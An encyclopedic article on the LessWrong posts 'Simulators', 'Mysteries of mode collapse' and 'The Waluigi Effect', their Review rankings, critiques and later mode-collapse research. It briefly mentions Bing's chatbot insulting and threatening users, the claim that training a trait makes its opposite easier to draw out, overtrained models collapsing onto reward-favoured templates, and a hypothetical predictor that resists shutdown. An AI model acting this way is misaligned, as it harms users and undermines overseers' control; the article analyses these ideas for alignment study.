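# Simulators, Mode Collapse and the Waluigi Effect in the LessWrong Reviews of 2022 and 2023

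## The three posts and how LessWrong's annual Review ranked them

LessWrong is an online forum for essays on reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, founded it in 2009, and many AI safety researchers publish there before or instead of writing for journals. Between September 2022 and March 2023, three LessWrong posts gave those researchers an early vocabulary for large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

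The first post, "Simulators", was published on 2 September 2022 by a pseudonymous contributor, janus. It argues that a model trained to predict text is a simulator of many possible characters and processes, and that it is a mistake to treat the model as an agent with its own goals. On 8 November 2022 janus published "Mysteries of mode collapse", which reported that some of OpenAI's further-trained models had lost much of their variety and gave the same few answers to open questions with great confidence. Both posts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Another contributor, Cleo Nardo, published the third post, "The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)", on 3 March 2023, a few weeks after Microsoft's new Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening some of its users. Nardo claimed that training a model to show a desirable trait makes it easier to draw out the exact opposite. The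 effect is named after Waluigi, the scheming counterpart of the good-natured Luigi in Nintendo's games.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In training, developers run the model over a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process on more text. This is called next-token prediction, and a model with no other training is called a base model.

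Generating text also requires sampling, in which software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Two runs from the same starting text can therefore draw different tokens and produce quite different stories. A setting called temperature (*T*) controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to about 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%.

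The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. In Nardo's example, a model given the question "What's the capital of France?" will tend to continue with "Paris", because correct answers often follow questions on the internet. But misconceptions, myths and jokes follow questions too, so a bare question sometimes gets a bad answer. To get around this, people who write prompts describe a smart, honest assistant, have a second character ask it the question, and leave the model to supply the reply. The model can use only as much of this scene as fits in its context window, the limited stretch of recent text that it can take into account. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a window of 2,048 tokens, and anything further back had no effect on what came next.

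A base model continues documents and does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers turn it into an assistant with more training, usually of two kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue next-token prediction on examples of good output alone, often conversations that people have written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgments of the model's own answers. A reward model learns to predict those judgments, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so the algorithm maximizes *r* − *β*·KL, where *r* is the predicted score, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Next-token prediction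 favors a model that matches the full distribution of possible continuations, whereas in RLHF only the penalty term holds the model to that distribution. This difference matters for all three posts.

### How the Review works

LessWrong readers vote posts up or down as they read, and a post's karma is the running total of those votes. The LessWrong Review is a separate, slower process, held each December and January for posts at least a year old. *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, the announcement that opened the round for "Simulators" and "Mysteries of mode collapse", contrasted the Review with the pursuit of karma and asked which posts had "withstood further and extended scrutiny".

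The first phase, nomination, lasts two weeks. Members whose accounts predate the year under review cast preliminary votes, and a post needs two votes to advance (two positive votes in the 2023 round). Four weeks of discussion follow, during which anyone may write a review, including the post's author. A post with no review by the end of this phase drops out, however popular it was at nomination.

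In the final vote, which lasts another two weeks, a member can give a post +1 for "good", +4 for "quite important" or +9 for "a crucial piece of intellectual progress", and can also vote against it. A vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n*+1)/2 points, so the three grades use 1, 10 and 45 points. Each member has 500 points, enough for eleven votes of +9 or fifty of +4. If a member exceeds this limit, the system scales down all of that member's votes in proportion.

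LessWrong permanently displays the fifty highest-ranked posts from each Review. It printed the winners of the first three Reviews as books, then stopped because of the staff time involved. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) introduced a web page to replace the printed books. The page sorts each year's top fifty into six themed "books", two of them on AI.

Nominations for posts from 2022 opened on 4 December 2023. The final vote began on 15 January 2024 and, according to *Vote in the LessWrong review!*, ran to the end of that month. Raemon (2024), in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, opened the round for posts from 2023 on 4 December 2024 with phases of the same length, which put the final vote in the second half of January 2025.

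Between the two rounds, LessWrong changed how it weighted members' votes. Until then, votes from members with at least 1,000 karma had counted three times as much as anyone else's. Raemon thought this cutoff gave too much power to people who had just passed 1,000 and too little to much longer-standing members. Since the 2023 round, a member's vote has counted in proportion to the strength of their "strong vote" in ordinary karma voting, which grows more slowly as karma accumulates. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that most long-term users have eight or nine times the minimum weight, and a few have fourteen times.

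### The results

LessWrong's members wrote 5,330 posts in 2022. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that 579 of these received at least one preliminary vote, 363 received two or more, and 168 had a review by the final vote. The 333 voters gave 161 of them a positive total. The published lists count from zero, so "Simulators", at number 14, took fifteenth place, and "Mysteries of mode collapse", at number 96, took ninety-seventh. Of the two, only "Simulators" is in the permanent display.

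| Post | Year reviewed | Karma | Place by karma | Place in the Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Simulators" | 2022 | 606 | 4th | 15th of 161 |
| "Mysteries of mode collapse" | 2022 | 283 | 39th | 97th of 161 |
| "The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)" | 2023 | 630 | 2nd | not listed |
| "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" | 2023 | 409 | 11th | 36th of 214 |
| "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned" | 2023 | 400 | 12th | 65th of 214 |
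| "Cyborgism" | 2023 | 337 | 20th | 66th of 214 |
| "Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs" | 2023 | – | outside the top 50 | 120th of 214 |

The karma figures come from LessWrong's archives for the two years, and they keep changing. LessWrong's topic page *Waluigi Effect* later listed Nardo's post at 638.

After nominations, "Simulators" ranked third in the list of twenty leading posts that RobertM (2023) published in *The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase*, behind Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" and "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". It then received eight reviews, more than any other post near the top of the karma table, while "Mysteries of mode collapse" received one. The published results don't explain why "Simulators" later fell to fifteenth, but shifts of that size were common. Over the same weeks, "The shard theory of human values" fell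 from fifteenth to forty-ninth, and "Let's think about slowing down AI" rose from ninth to fourth.

Four posts in the 2023 list belong to the same discussion as janus's and Nardo's posts. Yudkowsky's "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" ranked highest of the four, and its argument became a standard objection to "Simulators". "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned", by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, collects the chatbot transcripts that Nardo used as evidence. "Cyborgism" proposes that researchers use language models to extend their own thinking. "Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs" connects janus's view to active inference, a neuroscience theory of perception and action.

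### The missing post

"The Waluigi Effect" had the second-highest karma of any 2023 post, behind "SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)", a study of strange tokens that break language models. "SolidGoldMagikarp" finished nineteenth in the Review, but "The Waluigi Effect" does not appear in the list.

A post could fail to appear because it got too few nominations, nobody reviewed it, or its final vote total was not positive. LessWrong has not said which of these applied. Too few nominations would be odd for a post with over 600 karma, since two positive votes were enough. A missing review seems more likely than a failed final vote, judging by the previous year's figures. In that round, for 2022, 195 of the 363 posts that passed nomination were eliminated because nobody reviewed them, while only seven of the 168 that reached the final vote failed to get a positive total.

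The 2023 archive supports the same conclusion but does not settle it. LessWrong shows review counts beside posts there, and "The Waluigi Effect" has no count. Of the fifty posts with the most karma, fifteen are missing from the ranking, and none of those has a review count. But another fifteen posts without a count were ranked, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", although the rules required a review for that, so the counts must be incomplete. LessWrong also keeps a running list of reviews, without the titles of the posts. One is plainly about "SolidGoldMagikarp", but the vast majority of the list contains nothing recognizable as a review of "The Waluigi Effect". Probably nobody reviewed it, though a negative vote is also possible, so its absence from the ranking cannot be taken as a verdict on its argument.

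A year earlier, in the comments under the announcement of the 2022 round, one participant had argued for reviewing posts that many members disliked, such as the Waluigi post and "Simulators". Even if every voter thought them bad, the participant argued, it would be terrible not to review them, "given the importance they had in the discourse nevertheless". The Waluigi post was not yet eligible, and the 2023 round was the only one in which it could be reviewed. The next Review covered posts from 2024, under the same conditions for listing, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

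### What a rank measures

A post's rank in the Review reflects how important it seemed, about a year later, to the few members who chose to vote. In the 2022 round, 333 voters cast 5,007 votes across 168 posts, about thirty per post. In the 2023 round, 408 people voted, but only 161 of them cast the six votes the organizers had asked for, and 100 people wrote reviews.

The voters were also unrepresentative of the forum's readers. In the 2022 round, the 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma, a little over a third of the total, cast 56% of the votes. With the threefold weighting, they accounted for roughly four-fifths of the outcome, assuming their votes were about as strong as other people's. Members earn karma from each other, so the ranking leans toward the judgment of people whose contributions the forum already liked.

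That judgment differs from readers' first reaction. "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects" had 309 karma, not much more than "Mysteries of mode collapse", and came sixth. "Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records" had 331 and came 133rd. So the ninety-seventh place of "Mysteries of mode collapse" reflects more than its modest karma. Voters looking back in January 2024 ranked it well below "Simulators" for lasting importance.

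The ranking says much less about whether janus was right. The grades on the ballot run from "good" to "crucial", with no separate mark for accuracy, so a voter could give +9 to a post that was wrong but influential. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* did urge reviewers to ask whether a post's claims were accurate and testable, so the written reviews are a better guide to the arguments than the vote totals. The ranking also compares very different kinds of posts. "Mysteries of mode collapse", a set of observations about particular OpenAI models, finished one place below a piece called "everything is okay" and seven places above a long investigation of activated charcoal as a hangover remedy.

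## Language models as simulators: the argument and its reviewers

In his review of "Simulators", Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the post's core thesis wrong. In a self-review, janus wrote that it "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things". They were largely judging different claims. Janus meant that a model supplies the rule by which a text unfolds, while Habryka objected to the idea that a model works internally by simulating whatever produced the text.

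### From prediction to simulation

Janus argues that reinforcement learning tends to produce agents, meaning systems that choose actions for their results, and that next-token prediction gives a base model no comparable incentive. In reinforcement learning, a system's actions usually affect what it sees next. A game-playing program's moves, for example, change the position it faces, and training strengthens the moves that led to wins. A base model's predictions don't affect what it sees later in training, because the next input comes from the real text.

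Transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT, reuse calculations from earlier positions when predicting later ones, so training also favors calculations that will be useful several tokens on. janus acknowledged this in a comment, but pointed out that the output still affects the loss only through its accuracy on the current token. Training can therefore teach a model to anticipate how a paragraph will end without rewarding it for bringing that ending about.

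Repeated sampling turns these predictions into a process, because each sampled token becomes part of the text used to predict the next one. If the prompt introduces a smuggler planning to cross a border, the continuation may show the smuggler bribing guards and forging papers, which is goal-directed behavior by any ordinary standard. But the same model will also write the guards who are trying to catch the smuggler, and the plan may fail because the smuggler is overconfident, as often happens in stories. When the scene changes, the smuggler may disappear from the text.

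Janus concludes that the goal belongs to the character, not the model. Janus calls the model a simulator and the smuggler a simulacrum. A simulacrum can also be something without goals, such as a storm.

The post's main analogy is with physics. The laws of physics govern a student taking an exam, but a wrong answer is the student's failure, not a failure of physics, since another student under the same laws may get it right. Janus makes the same point with Conway's Game of Life, in which fixed rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, but this movement is not a property of the rules.

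On this view, a wrong answer from GPT-3 on a test shows that one prompt led to a text with a wrong answer in it, and a different prompt might do better. Janus cited gains of up to 30% in benchmark accuracy from just reordering the examples in a prompt.

The analogy fails on where knowledge is stored. A student's knowledge of the course is in the student's brain, not in the laws of physics. A language model's knowledge is mostly in the model, which corresponds to the laws, while the prompt may be only a few words long. Janus acknowledged this difference and left it for a later post.

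In the post, janus derives the "prediction orthogonality thesis" from the split between rule and character. The older orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If agents of every kind can exist, and a model can in principle predict them, then a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of competence up to the limit of its own power. A better predictor can still simulate a foolish character convincingly, so falling loss does not by itself mean that the model or its characters are becoming better at pursuing goals.

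### Agents, oracles, genies and tools

Janus proposed the term "simulator" because the existing terms seemed to mislead people. Much early writing on AI risk imagined agents, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter called "Oracles, Genies, Sovereigns, Tools". An oracle is built to answer questions truthfully, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does one specific job.

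GPT can behave like an oracle, a genie or a tool, but janus argues that its training aims at none of these. An oracle is meant to give correct answers, whereas a base model is trained to match its training text, errors included. It may answer a question falsely, or continue with another question, if that is what usually follows on the internet. Following instructions is only one of the patterns in human writing, so "genie" describes a small part of what the model can produce. "Tool" implies a specialized purpose that GPT never had.

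"Agent" is harder to dismiss, because one could call GPT an agent whose only goal is to predict text or play roles well. Janus replies that such an agent should try to make its future text easier to predict, improve itself and resist being switched off. Training doesn't encourage this, because the model never generates text during training and so never benefits from the effects of doing so. Janus says that adding a hidden role-player to the explanation is like describing physics as an agent that cares about obeying the laws of physics.

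The argument assumes that the model is "inner-aligned", meaning that it has really learned the prediction objective, as janus states in the post's summary and again in a footnote. Low loss does not guarantee this, because a model could learn some other goal that produces good predictions on the training text but different behavior elsewhere. For such a model, janus accepts that the prediction orthogonality thesis might not hold. The argument therefore shows what a successful predictor would be like, but leaves open whether any particular large model is one. One commenter preferred to say that GPT "currently produces simulations", because "is a simulator" suggests that this behavior will last.

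### Predicting a hash

Habryka based the main objection on Yudkowsky's "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators". Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. Predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is extremely hard when the primes are large. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs solved it by thinking as humans do. The essay ends by calling GPTs "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors".

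Habryka's version uses a hash function, which turns any input into a short, random-looking string. Computing a hash takes a tiny fraction of a second, but if the function is well designed, there is no known practical way to recover the input except to guess inputs and check each one. Suppose someone picks 20 random lowercase letters, computes their hash, and posts the hash followed by the letters. A model reading from left to right has to predict the letters from the hash. There are 26²⁰ possibilities, or about 2 × 10²⁸. If the model can't reverse the hash, its best option is to give each letter a probability of 1/26, for a loss of about 3.3 per letter and 65 in total. A model that could reverse it would have a total loss close to zero.

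Simulating the person who wrote the post would not help, because that person had the letters first and swapped the order only when pasting, so the text doesn't follow the order of events. Habryka infers that a good predictor must do a lot of direct problem-solving that doesn't resemble the process that produced the text, and gives arithmetic and hard geography questions as everyday cases. Actors similarly think about the historical period and which scenes will be difficult, and none of that is a simulation of the character's mind.

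This is a strong argument against the idea that a model works by re-enacting whoever wrote its training data. It also shows that the training objective can reward abilities beyond those of humans. But it doesn't show that any model can reverse a hash, and neither Habryka nor Yudkowsky suggested that GPT-4 could.

Habryka also listed false or unjustified conclusions that readers had drawn from "Simulators". Some had ruled out that base models could have situational awareness, meaning any sensitivity to the circumstances in which they are running. Some had predicted that language models could not outperform people at various tasks because they only simulate human thinking, but by the time of the review models had outperformed people at some of those tasks. Others thought that developers could safely scale up existing designs without limit because the result would only be a more faithful simulation.

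Habryka thought that the post itself made these predictions, but was not sure. The text gives little support for the one about human limits. Janus wrote that a system able to predict everything would be "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts", which is close to Yudkowsky's own point. But janus's evidence for this was weak. The post claimed that Decision Transformer, a model that learns to act by predicting recorded behavior, had achieved leading results after training on random behavior. A commenter who had run such experiments reported that it performed only 4% as well with random data as with expert data. On unlimited scaling, janus's assumption about inner alignment allows for the kind of danger that those readers dismissed.

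### What the simulation is a simulation of

Several commenters replied that Habryka had misread the post. Charlie Steiner, one of the people Habryka had invited to debate it, took "GPT is a simulator" to mean that generating text is a simulation in which the text is the state of the world and GPT contains the rule for getting from one state to the next. He thought it was a mistake to read the phrase as saying that GPT holds an internal picture of the Earth and runs it forward to find the next word. Another participant compared GPT to GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the weather from past patterns without calculating atmospheric physics cell by cell.

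The hash is not a counterexample to Steiner's reading, because the rule linking a hash to the letters after it is a part of the text's "physics" that no existing model has learned. But Habryka then asked what a claim this weak predicts. Almost any system that feeds its output back into itself would count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, the game-playing program that searches through possible future moves.

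Steiner answered with an example from chess. If AlphaZero takes over one of Magnus Carlsen's games after 20 moves, it won't continue in Carlsen's style, because it was trained to choose winning moves whoever was playing. A model trained to predict many players' games, however, has to continue in the style of the game so far. Steiner accepted that the simulator framing is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction. Its advantage is that it combines several ideas in one word, which helps people write prompts for base models.

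Another commenter drew a rule of thumb from the framing, which was that a model will continue a text as the real-world process most likely to have produced it would. Habryka replied that this merely restates the training task and fails for models with more knowledge than any living person, since no human process could have produced their output. The commenter limited the rule to base models and gave an example. It is hard to get a base model to write a careful, well-reasoned rap about the benefits of blood donation, because few people would write one, and the usual solution is a prompt that makes such an author seem likely.

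Habryka is right that the rule adds no information to a full description of the training. It is still useful to someone who would otherwise expect the model to be an oracle or an agent, because it explains why a question without context can get a bad answer and why the wording of the prompt matters so much. It explains almost nothing about how the model arrives at its probabilities.

Long outputs are a separate problem for the framing. A model is trained to continue real text, but during generation it continues text that is partly its own output. Critics outside the Review expected errors to accumulate until the text no longer resembled anything in the training data, and a stronger model might detect that the text came from a language model. A rule that is accurate for single steps can therefore still produce an unrealistic long simulation.

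Davis, a LessWrong contributor, conceded Habryka's point about the internals and suggested that janus could have chosen a different word. Davis thought the important point was that fitting a model to the internet had copied some of the intelligence recorded there, which Bostrom's categories had not anticipated and which "would have sounded nuts in 2014".

### A name for what people already knew

The most enthusiastic review came from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who had worked with GPT models for years. On first reading, nostalgebraist found the post obvious, but came to value it later when arguing with people who treated GPT as an agent maximizing something or judged it by its answers to single test questions. These views had already seemed wrong, but each had needed its own rebuttal. Now nostalgebraist could answer them all by saying, "it seems like you aren't thinking of GPT as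 a simulator!" People tended to agree and then, to nostalgebraist's puzzlement, keep making the same mistakes.

This is compatible with janus's modest self-review. Janus wrote that the post's contribution was to point out things that some readers had missed and introduce words for them, and added that it would feel like an abysmal failure if "Simulators" turned out to be janus's most significant contribution to AI alignment.

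The alignment researcher Alex Turner thought the new vocabulary did harm. Turner argued that we explain nothing about how GPT-4 works when we say it wrote something because it was simulating someone who would write it, and that this can give us a false sense of understanding. But Turner credited the post with showing how wrong earlier speculation about oracles and agents had been.

Turner also cited the reversal curse, a finding that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that "B is A". For example, a model trained on text saying that a certain person wrote a certain song might be unable to name the writer when asked about the song. Turner called this "big evidence against the simulators hypothesis", arguing that intelligent inner beings controlling the output would remember the reversed fact.

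One reply was that people have the same weakness. They usually find it easier to recall what a foreign word means than to produce the word from its meaning, so a faithful simulation of a person might well show the reversal curse. Another reply was that the post never proposed inner beings. This seems decisive, since janus wanted a word for something that role-plays "minus the implication that someone is behind the mask". Turner's complaint about false understanding is harder to answer, and Steiner's list of mistaken readings tends to support it.

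### Later uses of the idea

Scott Alexander brought the post to a wider audience in January 2023 with *Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander applied the idea to ChatGPT, which had come out after janus's post, and described it as GPT simulating the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The essay also used a popular image in which the underlying model is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and the assistant is its mask.

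Some readers took the image further than janus's argument allows. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that users can't know whether the shoggoth is suffering, because they only talk to the mask. The same writer claimed never to have seen anyone disagree with "Simulators". Another contributor, violet hour, pointed to the objections by Habryka and Turner, and noted that a shoggoth with feelings of its own is the kind of hidden performer that janus had rejected.

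The idea reached an academic journal in 2023, when *Nature* published "Role play with large language models" by Murray Shanahan and colleagues. The paper cites "Simulators", and janus's self-review describes it as restating the same concepts. In one of its examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions may say it has thought of an object, although the model has not settled on one. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply several times, different objects can appear, each consistent with the earlier answers. Similarly, several characters remain possible during a conversation, and sampling picks one of them.

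*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* also discusses janus's post directly and includes a table translating its terms into those of predictive processing, the theory that brains work by constantly predicting their sensory input. janus, who had not known about the theory when writing "Simulators", agreed with the translation.

The idea of treating a chatbot as a character has sources other than janus. Shortly after GPT-3's release in 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, as janus acknowledges in the post. In the 2025 essay "the void", nostalgebraist developed the idea by asking what the assistant character is supposed to be like. Developers first had base models write dialogue for a helpful AI assistant when no such assistant existed, so the training text contained little to base the character's inner life on.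 Under Anthropic's similar "persona selection model" (2026), a model learns to simulate many characters in its initial training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

"Simulators" is about base models, and janus listed the effect of later training as an open question. In a comment, janus described a case in which the framing still applies after reinforcement learning. Under the penalized reward described earlier, *r* − *β*·KL, the optimal model multiplies each text's original probability by *e*^(*r*/*β*), then rescales the results to sum to one. When *β* is 1, this has the same form as updating the base model's probabilities on a piece of evidence, so the result is still a simulator, conditioned on text that scores well. But janus noted that Anthropic had used a *β* of about 0.001, which is like counting the same evidence a thousand times, and that developers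 stop training long before the model reaches that optimum. Anthropic also left open whether its persona selection model would still describe assistants well as developers do more of this later training.

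## Mode collapse: why fine-tuned models lose variety

"Simulators" left open how later training changes a base model. Two months later, "Mysteries of mode collapse" described what janus had seen in text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When janus ran the same prompt several times, this model often produced almost the same text each time, while the outputs of davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, varied widely. Janus called this mode collapse, meaning "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns".

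The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator trains against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. In a GAN, mode collapse means that the generator produces little except a few kinds of picture that the second network classifies as real. A generator trained on handwritten digits might draw only ones and sevens. That generator may never have produced a wider variety, whereas text-davinci-002 came from a base model that did.

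### Bugs, random numbers and wedding parties

At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 kept answering "Are bugs real?" by saying that there is no one answer to this question. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. It gave nearly the same reply to "Are AIs real?" Janus first guessed that OpenAI's training examples included evenhanded answers to controversial questions, and that the model had overlearned the pattern. But the model showed similar repetition with a story in the style of the forum 4chan, narrated by a lawyer working for LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers believed was conscious. The narrator kept leaving just as the story got going, which OpenAI's examples were unlikely to have taught.

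Janus and a collaborator, Ian McKenzie, then asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Over a range of prompts, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. People are bad at picking random numbers, so a model imitating a person should be somewhat biased. To rule out this explanation, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still favored the highest number. It did give a fairly even spread when the prompt looked like a session in the programming language Python, so it had not lost the ability altogether.

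Janus also edited the reply about bugs partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. In one case, Janus inserted text about people who mistake shadows for substance, and the reply still ended with exactly the same sentence, which left it up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. Janus called such endings attractors because the text returned to them after being edited. Janus had found nothing like them in the base model, even at low temperature.

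The most extreme example of an attractor came from Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. His team had accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The team tested it only on prompts from a fiction dataset, and every story ended in a wedding party, usually after a sensible transition. At least once, the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

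### Why a higher temperature did not help

Some people suggested to janus that text-davinci-002 was behaving like a base model at a lower temperature. If so, raising the temperature should have restored the variety. Little changed at 1.4. At 1.9, the output soon became incoherent, but it followed the usual template until the first nonsense word.

Suppose, for example, that a model assigns 99.9% probability to the template's next token, 0.05% to one sensible alternative, and the remaining 0.05% equally to 50,000 nonsense tokens. At a temperature of 1.9, the nonsense tokens' combined probability rises to about 75% and the template token's falls to 24%, while the sensible alternative's is still below 0.5%.

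The random numbers are stronger evidence, because changing the temperature never changes the order of the probabilities. Text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers appeared unrelated to davinci's. Janus suspected that text-davinci-002 was actually based on another model, code-davinci-002, but that model's ranking was close to davinci's.

In the comments, one reader argued that much of the sameness was intended. If a model thinks a claim is 80% likely, a user wants to hear "probably" every time, not "yes" in four replies out of five and "no" in the fifth. This is a good defense of confident answers to factual questions, but not of a loaded die. The same reader explained the die by pointing out that a reward model scores each answer separately, so an answer earns nothing for adding variety to the set.

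### The wrong training method

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". On 19 November 2022, eleven days after publishing it, janus posted *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which reported that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Janus had discussed the model with dozens of people for months without anyone objecting. OpenAI's blog had mentioned a "similar but slightly different" method in a side note. Janus apologized for helping to spread the error, shortened the title, and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post attributed text-davinci-002's behavior to RLHF.

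OpenAI soon published a description of its models, which a commenter summarized under the update. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF.

This correction rules out the claim that RLHF directly caused mode collapse in text-davinci-002, but it doesn't affect the observations of that model or the claim that further training can cause mode collapse. RLHF could still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the top-rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their patterns. The argument about separately scored answers also still applies, since labelers who rate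 single outputs don't reward variety either.

The evidence that RLHF can also produce attractors is the wedding parties and a summarizing model that OpenAI deliberately overtrained. The summarizer wrote its summaries to one template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees". Both cases involve excessive training, so they are weak evidence about RLHF at normal strength.

### Testing the RLHF explanation

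Many people continued to blame RLHF. In March 2023 a researcher at Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work, challenged them in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The post measured the entropy of the models' random numbers. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the options. If all 101 numbers are equally likely, it is about 6.7 bits. If one number has a 70% probability and the others share the rest equally, it is about 2.9 bits.

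The researcher compared a base model with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on four prompts, two from janus and two new ones that imitated computer sessions. Text-davinci-002 did collapse on janus's two prompts, but text-davinci-003 did not settle on 97. The base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the other two across the four prompts. The researcher also gave davinci the story about LaMDA's lawyer, and somebody left in six of the first ten continuations. This only slightly weakens janus's claim that the ending was strange, because the test used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

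The post suggested that RLHF might even protect variety through its KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. But the researcher acknowledged in the comments that Anthropic had said the penalty might not matter in its own training. The post also argued that text-davinci-002 probably didn't get its habits from RLHF outputs, because text-davinci-003's outputs were varied. This is weak evidence, since text-davinci-003 came later and can't have supplied text-davinci-002's training data.

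Commenters pointed out that davinci was the wrong base model, and the researcher added code-davinci-002. Davinci had shown by far the lowest entropy of the three models, but this striking result disappeared with code-davinci-002 as the base model.

A more serious objection was that entropy at the next token could miss a loss of variety completely. A model whose stories all end in weddings may still have plenty of choices at each word. One commenter had spent hours generating Japanese poetry and found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002, with every poem reading like a greeting card. The commenter proposed comparing whole texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The researcher had already tried this and given up, because the embeddings put similar completions far apart.

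The post ultimately accepted that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published the same month, showed RLHF making a model's probabilities less accurate and more concentrated. It maintained only that the effect was less clear-cut than people on LessWrong believed, and that nobody had given a strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from fine-tuning.

### One short review

The review that qualified *Mysteries of mode collapse* for the final vote is a few sentences long and doesn't mention the correction. The reviewer thought the post's main contribution was popularizing a phrase for the phenomenon, and called the rest a case study whose exact details were not very important. In a later edit, they added that the post had introduced more useful and general concepts than they remembered.

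The reviewer also valued the post as an example of a rarely published kind of research. Janus had drawn questions from watching what models did in open-ended text, instead of choosing them in advance. The moderator who had selected the post for LessWrong's curated list was less forgiving, and wrote after the correction that they probably wouldn't have selected it had they known about the error.

### Raters prefer familiar text

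Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Verbalized Sampling* that mode collapse comes partly from the people who rate answers, because they prefer text that feels typical even when it is no better. To test this, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal ratings for correctness. Raters tended to call the answer to which two large base models assigned a higher probability more helpful. A one-standard-deviation advantage in average log-probability per token raised an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%.

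Suppose the reward is *u* + *α* log *p*, where *u* is an answer's real quality, *p* is its probability under the base model and *α* is the strength of the bias toward probable answers. The ideal RLHF model gives each answer a probability proportional to *p*^(1+*α*/*β*) · *e*^(*u*/*β*). If *α* equals *β*, the probabilities of equally good answers shift as token probabilities do at a temperature of 0.5. A smaller penalty *β* concentrates the probabilities more. Even a perfect reward model would learn this bias, because the ratings contain it.

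Typicality bias can explain why an assistant keeps telling the same joke, but not why text-davinci-002 answered 97. Raising probabilities to a power keeps them in the same order, so this bias alone would have left 42 as the most likely answer, as it was in the base model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether asking for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, would restore variety. They scored diversity from 0 to 100 by how far apart the answers' embeddings were, and averaged the scores over a range of models.

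| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for several at once. In its tests on questions with many correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no benefit from asking for probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all possible answers covered 93% of them, compared with 78% for the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*. Whether or not the probabilities help, much of the variety is still in the model after training, as janus's Python prompt had suggested.

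*Verbalized Sampling* cites janus's post in the first sentence of its introduction as evidence that methods "like RLHF" can cause mode collapse. The post's wedding party example supports this claim, but its evidence from the model janus mainly studied does not.

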